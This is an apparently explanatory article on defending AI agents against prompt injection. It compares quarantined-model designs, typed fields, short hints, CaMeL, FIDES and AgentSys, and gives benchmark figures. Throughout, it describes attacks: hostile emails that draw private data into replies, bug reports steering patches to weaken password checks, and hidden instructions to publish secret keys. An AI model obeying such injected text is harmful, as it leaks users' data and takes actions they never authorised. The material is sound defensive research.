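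For approval to work, the assistant should ask for it rarely and show the user what matters. Some systems request approval automatically when untrusted data is about to affect a consequential action, but an assistant following that rule would ask for approval of every reply to an outsider that is based on private mail.

### Narrower settings

A designer can also limit what the assistant is able to do, so that less depends on the manager's attention.

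| Setting | What it prevents | What it leaves open | What it costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| The assistant can send only to the original sender | leaks by email to anyone else | a leak to the sender, who may be the attacker | copying in a colleague or forwarding the message |
| The assistant can only write drafts | any email leaving before the manager sends it | whatever the manager misses, and leaks through images or links | the manager's time on every reply |
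| The assistant cannot open private mail while it has an outsider's message in its context | an outsider's message drawing other emails into the reply | false statements or harmful instructions in the reply | the ability to look up what the sender wants |

Fixing the recipient of each reply is worthwhile because few replies need to go to anyone else. This would keep the lamp maker's correspondence from being sent to a third party, but the rival's quotation could still be sent to the lamp maker.

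Limiting the assistant to drafts is the least restrictive setting, since it can still do everything except send the email. How much time this saves depends on how good the drafts are. Dartmouth's *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients* (2026) describes an analysis of 146,000 conversations between patients and their primary care physicians. Patient Care Online's *AI Drafts for Patient Portal Replies* (2026) reports that the AI drafts often lacked clinical context and could add to the doctors' editing work. A manager who has to check each number against its source may also save little time.

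Keeping private mail away from the outsider's message gives the strongest protection against a leak, because the model can't disclose what it never received. PromptArmor found a similar flaw with images in the assistant from Grammarly, which belongs to the same company as Superhuman, but that assistant seemed to process only the open document and the user's questions, so private data and hostile text were unlikely to appear together. The separation has to cover the whole session, since the lamp maker's email stays in the assistant's context after the assistant closes it.

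Under this setting, the assistant can't carry out the original request. It can write a polite reply with blanks for the number of lamps and the delivery date, for the manager to fill in. This may be a good tradeoff for someone who answers a few such emails a day.

The manager could recover some of the lost convenience by naming the information to send: "Send the lamp maker our spring order forecast and the first delivery date the warehouse can manage." The orchestrator can then write the search terms from the manager's words. A quarantined model that never sees the lamp maker's email can extract one number and one date from the results, and the controller can put them into a short reply. The lamp maker's text no longer affects what the assistant looks up or discloses. OpenAI similarly advises users to give agents specific tasks instead of broad permission to deal with their email.

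To give this instruction, the manager has to read the email and decide what the supplier should know. That takes perhaps half a minute, and the assistant still does the searching and writing. But the mailbox also contains many messages from other outsiders, and the search may retrieve one of them. A hostile message from a third company could make the quarantined model return the wrong number of lamps, and the shop might order 4,000 instead of 400. The message could not put the overdraft letter into the field, which accepts only a number.

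## What typed fields cost in shopping, scheduling and bug-fixing agents

An agent that receives only numbers and fixed choices is hard to hijack, but it still has to do its job with that limited information. Jacob and colleagues measured how well agents can do so when buying a product, arranging a meeting or fixing a bug. They first published their method, type-directed privilege separation, in September 2025, and in the current version of their paper they test it on GPT-4o and GPT-5.2. All three jobs depend on what a stranger has written, so an orchestrator that handled the text only as opaque variables could not do them.

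The quarantined model may return only numbers, yes/no values and choices from a vetted list, none of which can carry an attacker's own words. Jacob and colleagues call the full set of values a handoff. They don't limit what the orchestrator may send to the quarantined model, which has no control over the system's actions.

### Two scores for each review

The shopping agent works in WebShop, a simulated store with about 1.2 million products. The user asks for a product with certain features at a certain price, and the agent searches, opens product pages and buys something. WebShop has no customer reviews, so the researchers had GPT-4o write some. The attacker adds alarming text to one review of the product that matches the request, to stop the agent from buying it.

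In the defended version, a quarantined model reads each review and returns two whole-number scores from 0 to 10, for how strongly the review supports the product and how relevant it is. The orchestrator uses the median of each score, the number of reviews and the rest of the product page, which the design treats as trusted.

The median limits how much one hostile reviewer can do. Suppose seven reviews of a lamp have support scores of 7, 8, 8, 8, 9, 9 and 9. If an injection turns one of the 9s into a 0, the median is still 8. But the median can also hide an honest warning. If one of the seven buyers writes that the plug gets hot and scorches the socket, that review might also score 0, and the orchestrator would still use a median of 8.

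### Time slots instead of emails

The scheduling agent exchanges emails with another person until they agree on a time, and it can read its user's private calendar. In the attack, the other person replies by asking for the week's calendar data. Jacob and colleagues put a code word in every calendar entry and counted an attack as successful if the word appeared in any email the agent sent.

In the defended version, a quarantined model turns the email thread into a list of proposed times, each chosen from the one-hour slots in a week. It also puts details such as the meeting's purpose and place in an opaque variable, which goes into the calendar entry unread. The orchestrator compares the proposed times with the calendar, then accepts one or suggests others. A separate model writes the reply and is isolated from the one that reads the correspondent's emails.

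### Code locations instead of a bug report

For bug fixing, the researchers adapted mini-swe-agent, a program in which a model reads a bug report, runs shell commands in a copy of the code and produces a patch (a set of code changes). Anyone can post a bug report to a public repository, as the attack on Cline's triage bot showed. The defended version therefore works in four steps.

1. A quarantined agent reads the report and explores a copy of the code. It returns one of 52 kinds of bug, one of three sizes of fix, and a list of places in the code. For each place, it gives a file number, the first and last lines, and one of eight roles, such as a region suspected to contain the bug.
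2. A planner receives these values and a clean copy of the code, but not the report. It writes three plans for a fix in ordinary prose.
3. A judge compares the plans, with access to the report and the quarantined agent's own attempt at a fix. It returns only the number of the best plan.
4. The orchestrator receives the typed values and the chosen plan, and writes the patch in another clean copy.

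This quarantined agent can run commands, unlike the quarantined model in Willison's pattern, but those commands don't affect the copy that produces the patch. The planner lets the orchestrator receive prose advice that no outsider wrote. A hostile report can influence which plan the judge picks, but it can't add text to any of the plans.

### Results

| Agent | Model | Tasks completed, undefended | Tasks completed, defended | Attack success, undefended | Attack success, defended |
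|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shopping | GPT-4o | 21.8% | 22.4% | 31.7% | 0% |
| Scheduling | GPT-4o | 90.0% | 91.0% | 63.0% | 0% |
| Bug fixing | GPT-5.2 | 68.3% | 45.0% | 98.9% | 0% |

The completion rates come from runs without an attack. The defended agents completed three more of 500 shopping requests and one more of 100 scheduling email threads, so those gains are probably chance. The loss in bug fixing is much larger, from 123 of 180 bugs fixed without the defense to 81 with it.

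The zeros follow from the design and don't depend on how well the attacks were written. But each test measured only one particular harm. In bug fixing, an attack counted as successful only if the patch contained an extra file requested in the injected text.

### Why bug fixing suffered

In shopping and scheduling, the orchestrator still receives nearly everything that counts towards success. A meeting succeeds if it falls in a slot that is free in both calendars, and the handoff consists of slots. WebShop scores a purchase on features and price, which the orchestrator can read on the product page. This scoring predates the reviews, so an agent that ignored them might do about as well. Reducing reviews to two scores did no harm in WebShop, but that is little evidence about purchases that depend on what the reviewers wrote.

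A bug report often says what the program should do instead, which the code doesn't show. Suppose a customer reports that an online shop's checkout took 20% off a gift card because the order also included a discounted lamp, and says that gift cards should keep their full value. The handoff might classify this as incorrect conditional logic with a small fix, and point to lines 40 to 58 of the file that calculates discounts. Those lines apply the discount to every item in the order, which looks reasonable. The planner might suggest changing how the discount is rounded, excluding items already on sale, or capping the total. The judge has read the report, which shows that all three plans are wrong, but it can only return 1, 2 or 3.

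Jacob and colleagues likewise attribute the loss to the importance of natural-language context in real bug reports. They took their bugs from SWE-bench Lite, a benchmark of 300 real GitHub issues, after removing 65 that seemed to be feature requests. A typed handoff would presumably do even worse on feature requests, since a feature that doesn't exist yet has no faulty lines to point to.

The fields still preserve a lot of useful information. In *Twin Agent*, Hu, Jacob and colleagues (2026) tested GPT-5.2 on 232 issues from the same benchmark, and an agent that received nothing from the report fixed none of them. The 45.0% achieved with typed fields is substantial by comparison, and close to the 48.0% that the older Claude 3.7 Sonnet achieves on the benchmark without any defence.

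### How much information the fields can carry

If a channel transmits every message without error, its capacity in bits is the base-2 logarithm of the number of possible messages, as *Methods for Formal Verification of Agent Skills* (2026) explains. That capacity limits both what an attacker can send to the orchestrator and what an honest worker can report.

For the bug-fixing handoff, assume that the quarantined agent lists five places in a repository of 2,000 files with 1,000 lines each. The capacity, including the choice of plan, is then

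5 × (log₂ 2,000 + log₂ 8 + 2 log₂ 1,000) + log₂ 52 + 2 log₂ 3 ≈ 178 bits.

The terms in brackets are the file, its role, and the first and last lines. The last two terms cover the kind of bug, the size of the fix and the chosen plan. The calculation slightly overstates the total, because the last line can't come before the first.

If a compromised worker can fill a prose summary with any sequence of 200 words from a vocabulary of 20,000, the summary can carry 200 × log₂ 20,000, or about 2,860 bits. Ordinary English is much more predictable, so 200 words of it carry about 1,200 bits, assuming roughly 1 bit per character and six characters per word, including the space.

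| What the orchestrator receives | Possible messages | Capacity |
|---|---|---|
| The best of three plans | 3 | 1.6 bits |
| One meeting time (nine slots a day for a week) | 63 | 6.0 bits |
| Two scores for one review | 121 | 6.9 bits |
| The full bug-fixing handoff and the choice of plan | about 2¹⁷⁸ | 178 bits |
| A 200-word summary in ordinary English | about 2¹²⁰⁰ | 1,200 bits |
| Any 200 words | about 2²⁸⁵⁸ | 2,858 bits |

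The full handoff can carry about a seventh as much information as an ordinary summary and a sixteenth as much as 200 arbitrary words. These capacities are per message, so repeated messages add up. They also hold only if the orchestrator learns nothing from other signals, such as how long the worker took. *L3M* (2026) states this condition for a similar design, in which a quarantined agent answers one question about a bug report with one of three fixed words.

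At 4.7 bits per letter, the handoff's 178 bits could spell out 37 letters, enough for a short command. But the orchestrator would have to decode the file and line numbers into letters, and the handoff can't contain an instruction to do so.

The handoff in bug fixing also has enough capacity for the information it loses, but no field for it. The sentence "Gift cards must keep their full value, but discounts also reduce them" has 70 characters, or about 70 bits at the same rough rate, which is well under half the handoff's capacity.

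### Asking questions instead of designing fields

Choosing the fields takes considerable work. Jacob and colleagues set aside 52 bugs for development and needed extensive testing before they settled on the bug-fixing handoff. They would like future methods to generate the fields automatically.

One alternative is to let the orchestrator write its own multiple-choice questions about the hidden text. Iskhakov (2025) proposes this in *The Archestra Dual LLM Pattern*, written for Archestra, a company that makes a security platform for AI agents. The quarantined model answers each question with only the number of an option. After several rounds, the orchestrator decides what to do. Names and other details that don't fit the options stay outside its context until the software produces the final response.

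In Iskhakov's example, a GitHub issue describes a small documentation typo and contains a hidden instruction to publish the company's secret keys. The orchestrator learns that the issue contains a request, that the request is for a change to the documentation, that it mentions specific files, and that it isn't urgent. The orchestrator never sees the hidden instruction, but it also doesn't know which typo to correct. Three yes/no questions and five kinds of request allow only 40 combinations of answers, or 5.3 bits.

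Iskhakov says Archestra tested the method against this attack, but his post contains only one example and no benchmark or success rates. When the questions aren't enough, the product asks a person to decide. He says this is rare but gives no figures.

*Untrusted Content Masking for Web Agents with Security Guarantees* (Nikolić, Zverev and colleagues, July 2026) tests the idea more rigorously. Its software substitutes a labelled placeholder for every part of a webpage that an outsider may have written. The orchestrator can ask a quarantined model up to five questions about each placeholder, and it chooses a type for each answer: a yes/no value, a number, a date or one of up to ten options. Five answers with ten options each allow 100,000 combinations, or 16.6 bits, which leaves little room to spell out the hidden text letter by letter.

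On 100 tasks across ten purpose-built websites, agents using three recent models did as well when outsiders' text was hidden as when it was visible. The typical cost per task was 1.05 to 1.84 times as high with the text hidden. Half the tasks didn't require any text from outsiders, and many of the others asked for something like a vote count, which fits a typed answer.

The researchers then tested the agents on 41 kinds of task on GitLab, a website for managing software projects. The agents completed most of them but gave up on four, all of which needed free text, such as the name of a project's most active contributor. Nikolić and colleagues recovered the lost performance by allowing text answers that the user had approved. This makes the user responsible for safety again, and people reviewing an agent's requests often approve unsafe ones.

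They also attacked the GitLab agent, running on Claude Sonnet 4, with injections they had strengthened because the originals no longer worked on recent models. These succeeded 17% of the time with no defence and never with the text hidden. When they deliberately left one hostile element visible, 6% succeeded, so the protection depends on labelling every element correctly.

### False values in the right format

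*On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (2026) shows that separating the two models stops injected tool calls but not injected content, so questions and fixed fields can both still pass on false values.

Nikolić and colleagues looked for ways to exploit this, assuming that an attacker could choose any answer of the right type. In one example, the user asks the agent to invite Marko to a project called "dotfiles". The project names are hidden from the agent, so it goes down the list and asks whether each one is "dotfiles". An attacker's project comes first and the quarantined model answers yes, so the agent invites Marko to that project without checking the others. Nikolić and colleagues suggest asking about all the projects at once and treating more than one yes as a sign of tampering, since the real project would also produce a yes.

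The bug-fixing agent could be misled in a more harmful way. A false report might point to the lines that check a customer's password and classify them as incorrect conditional logic. If one of the planner's three plans loosened the check, the report could lead the judge to choose it. Every field would hold a valid value and the patch would contain no extra file, so the test would record no attack. The threat model of Jacob and colleagues leaves out such misleading reports, so a person would still have to review the patch.

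### AgentSys and its text fields

Adding a text field seems an easy way to recover the missing information. *AgentSys*, from February 2026, uses such fields. Before the orchestrator calls a tool, it lists the fields the worker should return, such as a colleague's name and email address. The worker then reads the tool's output in a separate context and fills them in. The fields can be numbers, yes/no values or strings, and a string can hold any text.

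The format is also less strict than described. The paper says the answers are validated against the list of fields, but the rule it gives accepts any object in valid JSON, a standard format for structured data. A hostile email could therefore get the worker to put an instruction in the name field or add a field the orchestrator never requested. The paper acknowledges that text fields can carry an attacker's words, and that the orchestrator may struggle to choose suitable fields before it has read anything, which is the problem research agents face.

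*AgentSys* also uses a separate model to check any worker's tool call that might change something. This model doesn't read the outside text. If it rejects a call, another model removes passages in that text that look like instructions, and the worker tries again.

The main tests used AgentDojo, a benchmark of simulated banking, travel, messaging and office tasks, with a fixed style of attack.

| Model | Tasks completed, undefended | Tasks completed, defended | Attack success, undefended | Attack success, defended |
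|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 63.5% | 64.4% | 30.7% | 0.8% |
| GPT-4o | 70.9% | 76.7% | 51.7% | 2.5% |
| GPT-5.1 | 84.8% | 74.9% | 3.8% | 0.3% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 86.3% | 84.1% | 7.8% | 1.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 74.5% | 72.7% | 36.9% | 4.1% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 38.2% | 26.4% | 14.1% | 3.5% |

These are large reductions, and separating the contexts seems to account for most of them. With GPT-4o-mini, attacks succeeded 2.2% of the time when the researchers kept the separate contexts but removed the other protections, and 8.6% when they removed only the separate contexts. The paper suggests that the defence can also help an agent complete its tasks by keeping irrelevant text out of the orchestrator's context. This may be true of the two GPT-4o models, but the other four completed fewer tasks. The defence also used about four times as many tokens in the GPT-4o-mini tests. On a second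 benchmark, Agent Security Bench, attacks on GPT-4o-mini succeeded 4.25% of the time.

Unlike the zero rates for typed fields, these rates depend on how good the attacks are. An attack that told the worker to add an extra field raised the rate for GPT-4o-mini from 0.8% to 1.4%. When another model revised the attacks after each failure, the rate reached 2.1% overall and 6.9% in banking. These rates are still low, but the paper reports adaptive attacks only for GPT-4o-mini.

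### Hints of 100 characters

Hu and colleagues, some of whom also developed the typed fields, now allow free text but keep it very short. One agent reads the bug report and can see everything the orchestrator has done. Before each of the orchestrator's steps, this agent may send a hint with whatever the orchestrator needs to know next. The hint can be up to 100 characters, which is long enough for the sentence about gift cards.

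With these hints, GPT-5.2 fixed 62.5% of the 232 bugs, compared with 61.2% when it read the reports directly. The 45.0% figure comes from a different selection of bugs, so the two results aren't directly comparable, but there was no large loss this time. A hint may carry fewer bits than the typed handoff, but it can include information that no designer foresaw, and the agent can send another hint when the orchestrator gets stuck. The cost per bug was about twice that of an undefended agent.

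The security now rests on the observation that attackers seem to need long texts to hijack the best current models. A separate detector blocks suspicious hints, and the orchestrator is instructed not to treat a hint as a command. The success rate of fixed attacks fell from 97.0% to 0%. Hu and colleagues then used a model to develop short hostile hints and planted text in the bug reports telling the first agent to copy them. In a separate test, the agent copied the hints every time. In complete runs, at least one hostile hint got past the detector in 57 of the 232 cases, and the orchestrator carried out the attacker's change in 11 of those, or 4.7% of all cases.

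The researchers repeated each of these 11 runs five times and none of the attacks worked again, so they attributed the original successes to chance. An attacker who can post many reports could still succeed by chance. If each report had an independent 4.7% chance of success, at least one of 15 would more likely than not succeed. Longer hints generally made the agent more useful but easier to attack, and Hu and colleagues offer no formal guarantee at any length.

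Many of the hostile hints presented the attacker's change as a bug fix, for instance by claiming that a file had to contain a certain string. The sentence about gift cards is also a claim about what the code should do. The orchestrator can inspect the code before acting on either claim, but nothing in the code shows that gift cards should keep their full value, so a check that rejects every unsupported claim would also reject the real bug report.

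## How CaMeL and FIDES handle tasks that depend on untrusted text

CaMeL and FIDES, two systems from 2025, limit what an orchestrator can do as a result of untrusted text, whereas typed fields and short hints limit what it can learn from that text. In both systems, the controller records where each piece of data came from and checks that record before it runs a tool call. The check doesn't use AI, so persuasive wording has no effect on it.

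Costa and colleagues, who developed FIDES at Microsoft, give an example of a request that is hard for any such system: "complete the tasks due today in my TODO app". Suppose the manager of the online shop asks for this, and three items are due.

- Pay the lamp maker's March invoice.
- Tell the warehouse that Thursday's delivery will arrive at nine.
- Sort out the hot plugs with Nadia.

Suppliers as well as staff can add items to this list, so any of the three could come from an attacker.

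### CaMeL's program

In March 2025, Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues at Google DeepMind introduced CaMeL (short for "capabilities for machine learning") in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design*. CaMeL builds on the dual LLM pattern. As Willison explains, the orchestrator receives only the user's request and turns it into a program in a restricted version of Python. An interpreter inside the controller then runs the program and applies security rules at each step.

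Suppose the manager wants to send an invoice to the shop's accountant, whose address is in the notes from Monday's meeting. The program might look like this:

```
notes   = find_notes("Monday meeting")
address = ask_quarantined_model("accountant's address", notes, type=Email)
invoice = find_file("lamp invoice March")
send_email(to=address, attachment=invoice)
```

In the dual LLM pattern, hostile notes could supply an attacker's address. CaMeL closes this gap with an interpreter that attaches tags, called capabilities, to every variable to record where the data came from and who may read it. `address` inherits the tags of `notes`, so it is untrusted if outsiders can edit the notes. The rule for `send_email` requires a trusted recipient, so the interpreter sends the invoice only if the shop's policies already list the address as trusted, and otherwise asks the manager to approve it.

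Somebody has to write and update these policies. Willison calls CaMeL the first credible defence he has seen that doesn't just add more AI. But he worries about asking ordinary users to think through security policies, which he still finds difficult after two decades in the field.

CaMeL protects actions and private data, so it does not stop a hostile document from producing a misleading summary. Narisetty and colleagues note that its developers acknowledge this limit and demonstrated two ways to leak data from their own system. These leaks use side channels, in which an outsider learns something private from the program's behaviour. For example, if a program opens a supplier's webpage only when the shop's bank balance is below €5,000, the supplier can infer from a visit that the balance is below that amount, although nobody sent the figure.

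### FIDES and its labels

In FIDES (May 2025), the orchestrator chooses its tool calls one at a time, as usual, rather than following a fixed program. The controller labels everything that passes through it.

Each piece of data has a confidentiality label as well as an integrity label, the mark of trusted or untrusted. In a more detailed version, the integrity label lists everyone who could have written the data, while the confidentiality label lists everyone who may read it. A text based on two sources *x* and *y* then has the labels

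writers = writers(*x*) ∪ writers(*y*),

readers = readers(*x*) ∩ readers(*y*).

When a text draws on two sources, anyone who could write to either one might have influenced it, and only people allowed to read both can read it. For example, if the manager and the buyer can read a rival's quotation, and the manager and the accountant can read the bank's letter, only the manager can read a text that draws on both.

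The orchestrator's context also has labels, which can only become more restrictive as new text enters. Once the context contains an untrusted sentence, every tool call the orchestrator chooses is also untrusted. The standard policy for consequential actions requires a trusted call, so an agent that reads one message from a stranger cannot make payments for the rest of the session, even if the message was harmless.

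FIDES delays this loss by hiding text selectively. When part of a tool result would make the context's label more restrictive, the controller puts that part in an opaque variable and shows the orchestrator the rest. In a list of emails, the orchestrator might see the dates but not the subjects or bodies.

The orchestrator can then query a quarantined model about a variable, and the answer goes into another variable. It can also inspect a variable, which copies the contents and their label into its context. The label includes the data's type, so the policy can treat an untrusted yes/no value differently from untrusted prose. For example, the policy might still allow the orchestrator to create a calendar entry after it has inspected an untrusted yes/no value.

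### The to-do list in each system

CaMeL's orchestrator has to write its program before the list is opened. It can prepare for likely items by writing a branch for each of four categories, "payment", "message", "meeting" and "other", and having the quarantined model sort each item into one of them. The payment branch extracts the payee's account number and the amount. The interpreter can prompt the manager to approve a payment that uses an account number from the list, or the program can take the number from the shop's own supplier records instead. The message to the warehouse is no harder to handle.

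The item about Nadia ends up under "other". The program has no useful step for it, and the orchestrator can't add one because it never reads the item.

FIDES could handle the list as follows, if its policy accepts choices from a fixed list as safe.

1. The controller fetches the list and hides the three items in variables.
2. The orchestrator asks a quarantined model to choose the kind of task for each item, then inspects the three answers.
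3. For the invoice, the quarantined model extracts the account and the amount into variables, and the orchestrator passes them to the payment tool. It messages the warehouse in the same way.
4. The orchestrator inspects the item about Nadia. Its context now contains untrusted prose, so the controller blocks any later payment. The orchestrator can still look up complaints about hot plugs and report them to the manager.

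The order matters here. If the orchestrator inspected the item about Nadia first, the invoice would stay unpaid.

If the manager were the only one who could add items to the list, FIDES would treat the list as trusted and show it to the orchestrator. CaMeL would still hide it, because its orchestrator never receives the results of tool calls. The easiest fix for FIDES may therefore be to stop suppliers from writing to the list.

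The payment in step 3 also depends on how strict the policy is. FIDES can require a trusted recipient for a message while allowing untrusted text in the body. In their tests, Costa and colleagues used a weaker rule for payments. It checked whether the orchestrator had chosen the tool in a trusted context but ignored where the account number came from, so it would have allowed a payment to an attacker's account number in the invoice item.

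FIDES's rule for email would also have let the assistant leak the rival's price to the lamp maker. The controller sends a message even to a recipient who isn't entitled to read it if the orchestrator chose to send it in a trusted context, on the assumption that the user intended the disclosure. Opaque variables keep the context trusted, so the leaking reply would pass. FIDES also has a stricter rule that requires both a trusted context and an entitled recipient, but it would block the correct reply as well as the leak.

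### Data dependence, formally

Costa and colleagues define a task as *t* = (*q*, *T*, *D*), where *q* is the user's request, *T* is the list of tools, and *D* is the set of states the stored data might be in at the start. For a particular state *d*, ⟦*t*⟧ *d* is the set of action sequences that complete the task. The task is data independent if

⋂ (⟦*t*⟧ *d*)|¬Query ≠ ∅, with the intersection taken over all *d* in *D*.

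The mark ¬Query removes calls to language models from each sequence, leaving the tool calls and the final response. The intersection keeps only the sequences that work in every state. If at least one remains, a fixed series of actions can complete the task whatever the data contains, so the task is data independent. Otherwise, it is data dependent.

Suppose the manager asks the assistant to forward the newest customer message to billing. In state *d*₁ the message is about a double charge, and in *d*₂ it is about a hot plug. The assistant can fetch the message and forward it with the same two actions in both states, if an opaque variable counts as the same argument whatever text it stands for. For the to-do list, *d*₁ might contain only an invoice and *d*₂ only a message for the warehouse. No sequence of actions completes the task in both states, so the intersection is empty.

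Costa and colleagues also divide data-independent tasks into those that need a quarantined model, for example to summarise an email, and those that don't. They sorted all 97 user tasks in the AgentDojo benchmark. Their percentages correspond to these counts.

| Environment | Data independent, no quarantined model needed | Data independent, quarantined model needed | Data dependent |
|---|---|---|---|
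| Office work | 19 | 19 | 2 |
| Travel | 0 | 18 | 2 |
| Banking | 3 | 6 | 7 |
| Slack messaging | 4 | 8 | 9 |
| Total | 26 | 51 | 20 |

An itemised list in the same paper has 22 tasks in the data-dependent class, but one Slack task appears in two classes and the list contains one banking task too many.

### Results on AgentDojo

Narisetty and colleagues report that, using OpenAI's o3 model from April 2025, CaMeL completed 77% of the tasks, compared with 84% for an undefended agent, and that no injection within its threat model succeeded. CaMeL used about 2.8 times as many input tokens and 2.7 times as many output tokens as the undefended agent.

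Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on GPT-4o and o1, two OpenAI models from 2024. The table shows their average completion rates across the four environments in runs without an attack.

| Model | Undefended agent | Ordinary agent with the security policies | FIDES with the same policies |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 84.3% | 41.9% | 50.0% |
| o1 | 84.0% | 44.4% | 60.8% |

The paper emphasises that FIDES with o1 completes 16 percentage points more tasks than an ordinary agent under the same policies. But it also completes 23 points fewer than the undefended agent. With the policy checks switched off, that gap shrinks to 6.3 points, so most of the loss comes from blocked actions rather than difficulty in using variables.

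Reading untrusted text most clearly hurts task completion on Slack. Enforcing the policies reduced the ordinary GPT-4o agent's completion rate there from 93.3% to 20.0%, while FIDES completed 47.6% of tasks. Many of the banking failures were tasks the policies were meant to block, because the user asks the agent to read a file and follow its instructions, and the file makes the context untrusted. Other failures were due to the model's mistakes. In one Slack task, GPT-4o fetched a list of channels it didn't need and could then no longer finish the task.

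The benchmark counted one banking task as a success, although the reason it succeeded was questionable. The user wanted a new password if there was a suspicious transaction. The descriptions of the transactions were hidden, but the dates and amounts weren't. GPT-4o judged a large payment suspicious and changed the password without checking its description, which broke no rule.

To test security, Costa and colleagues used a fixed style of attack that names the agent's tools. It succeeded 152 times against the ordinary GPT-4o agent, 21 times against FIDES without policy checks, and never with the checks in place. Because the rules themselves block these attacks, a better-written injection shouldn't succeed either, as long as the data is labelled correctly. The researchers labelled a field untrusted if any of the benchmark's attacks used it, but a company labelling its own data wouldn't know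 in advance where an attacker will write.

The researchers also excluded attacks that changed only the agent's text output. In one travel attack, planted text got the agent to recommend a particular hotel. This is the same kind of harm as a misleading research report, and neither FIDES nor CaMeL prevents it.

The tests provide little evidence about the yes/no values and fixed choices that would help most with the to-do list. Costa and colleagues describe them but left constrained decoding out of the tested version because they found it unnecessary for most AgentDojo tasks.

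### Open-ended tasks in AgentDyn

Li, Wen and colleagues (2026) argue in *AgentDyn* that AgentDojo makes defences look more useful than they are. By their count, only 6 of its 97 tasks require the agent to plan as it works. Costa and colleagues count 20 data-dependent tasks, but they use a different test. They ask whether one series of actions works for all possible data, while Li and colleagues ask whether an agent can predict the plan from the request alone.

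In one AgentDojo task, the user wants to book a hotel in Paris if its rating is above 4. The task is data dependent because the right actions depend on the rating. But the agent can plan it in advance as a program with one condition, which suits CaMeL well. Tasks like this probably account for much of the difference between 6 and 20. The to-do list is hard by both tests, because nobody can write the conditions without knowing what kinds of items to expect.

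AgentDyn, released in February 2026, has 60 tasks in shopping, software projects and daily life, all of which require the agent to plan as it works. The average task takes 7.1 steps, compared with 3.5 in AgentDojo. Every task also contains a helpful instruction from an outside source. For instance, when the agent tries to transfer more than $500, the bank replies that it has emailed a verification code, so the agent has to open the inbox. In another scenario, a friend emails to ask for a new light bulb and gives her username and password so the agent can charge it to her account.

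Besides CaMeL, Li and colleagues tested three other defences that restrict an agent's actions. Before the work starts, Tool Filter removes tools that seem unnecessary. Progent checks the name and arguments of each tool call against rules that a language model writes and updates during the task. DRIFT, which some of the same researchers developed, starts with a plan but can approve departures from it.

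| Defence | Tasks completed without an attack, GPT-4o | Tasks completed without an attack, Gemini 2.5 Pro | Attack success, GPT-4o | Attack success, Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 53.3% | 51.7% | 37.8% | 20.6% |
| Tool Filter | 8.3% | 1.7% | 4.2% | 0% |
| CaMeL | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Progent | 6.7% | 25.0% | 1.7% | 1.6% |
| DRIFT | 30.0% | 36.7% | 0.8% | 1.1% |

CaMeL completed no tasks with any of the models tested, so its perfect security score means little. Tool Filter typically removed the tools the agent needed later, such as the one for opening the inbox. Progent's rules became less accurate as the number of tools grew, and by the end of a long task they often blocked almost everything useful.

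This result shows that a program written in advance can't handle such tasks, but it doesn't show how common they are, because Li and colleagues built the benchmark entirely from the kind of task that CaMeL's design rules out. They also told every agent to finish without asking the user for confirmation, because agents kept stopping to ask. CaMeL relies on such questions when a policy blocks an action. Allowing them might have helped a little, but approving a blocked action doesn't add a missing step to the program.

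The researchers did not test FIDES. It might do better on some of these tasks. For example, no outsider can write the bank's reply about the verification code, so the reply could carry a trusted label and go straight to the orchestrator. The code could pass from the email to the bank in an opaque variable. The friend's emailed request for a light bulb would be harder because it asks for a purchase and includes a password, and an assistant that acts on such messages without checking would be easy to exploit.

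These defences seem to help newer models less, at least against known attacks. Without any defence, Claude Sonnet 4.5, from 2025, completed 71.7% of the AgentDyn tasks. The standard attack succeeded against it 0.9% of the time, and an attack that Li and colleagues wrote for these scenarios succeeded 3.0% of the time. They acknowledge that their attacks are weak against recent models, so a determined attacker may succeed more often.

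Narisetty and colleagues also tested Progent independently, using part of AgentDojo and a small open model, Qwen2.5-7B. Progent reduced the attacks' average success rate from 25.8% to 4.2%. They then disguised the malicious action as a routine, authorised step, hoping that the model that writes Progent's rules would permit it. The success rate instead fell to 2.6%, possibly because the gentler wording also made the agent less likely to obey. Under the standard attack, Progent reduced the share of user tasks completed from 45.2% to 27.1% and required about 15 times as many model calls per task.

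### Labels on a worker's report

CaMeL and FIDES track data within one agent's work. In a system with several agents, when a worker reports an email's contents to the orchestrator, the email's label has to go with them. *Agentic AI Defense* (Yocam, Vaidyan and colleagues, 2026) tested this in a system whose agents use tools through the Model Context Protocol. In the test, an attacker hides an instruction in the logo of an email signature. One worker decodes the image, and the text passes through other agents to the orchestrator, which can export secrets.

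The controller labels the decoded text untrusted and signs the label with a key that no agent has. It also keeps its own record of what has entered each agent's context. The agents receive references to the data. Before a dangerous action, the controller looks up where that data came from.

The label survived up to ten relays between honest agents. When a compromised worker changed the text, forged a trusted label or removed the label, the signature no longer matched and the controller blocked the action. A signature alone couldn't stop a compromised orchestrator from presenting a genuine trusted label from a harmless file while acting on the hidden instruction. The controller blocked this only because its own record showed that untrusted text had entered the orchestrator's context.

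Yocam and colleagues next had one agent pass the decoded instruction to another. The label stayed with the message if it went through the controller, but was lost if the first agent restated the instruction in its own words on a channel that the controller didn't monitor. They leave rewording inside the model to future work, and suggest marking everything an agent writes as untrusted once its context contains untrusted text.

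FIDES already labels text derived from untrusted text as untrusted within its own loop. Extending this rule to workers' reports would keep the label through any rewording, but a worker that browses the web or reads customer messages could then never send a trusted report.

The defence stopped all 24 attacks in the tests, while a keyword filter let 62.5% through. This was a small experiment with one logo and a very small language model. The system labels text as untrusted only if it comes from a decoding tool on a prepared list or is derived from such text. When the researchers left a decoder off the list, its output was treated as trusted and the attack succeeded.

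### When the orchestrator has to read the text

The orchestrator can't choose its next action on the item about Nadia until it has read a sentence that an outsider may have written. The system can get someone to endorse the text or the action, continue with fewer powers, or decline that part of the job.

Endorsement means deciding that untrusted data is fit to act on. It is easiest when the data is a single value. In one of Yocam and colleagues' legitimate tasks, the agent had to pay an invoice whose number came from a scanned image. The controller blocked the payment until an authorised person or rule approved the number. With this approval step, the agent completed all three tasks instead of two, and the attack still failed because the attacker could not give approval.

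Endorsing prose is harder because the person has to anticipate everything the orchestrator might do after reading it. The manager can do this for a one-line item on a to-do list, but not for forty pages of search results. Frequent requests also lead people to approve unsafe actions, as the studies of human approval found.

A rule can replace the person, as when FIDES's policy accepts an untrusted yes/no value. Costa and colleagues also suggest that a system could upgrade a document's label after a filter finds no injection in it, but they warn that relying on such filters can weaken the guarantee.

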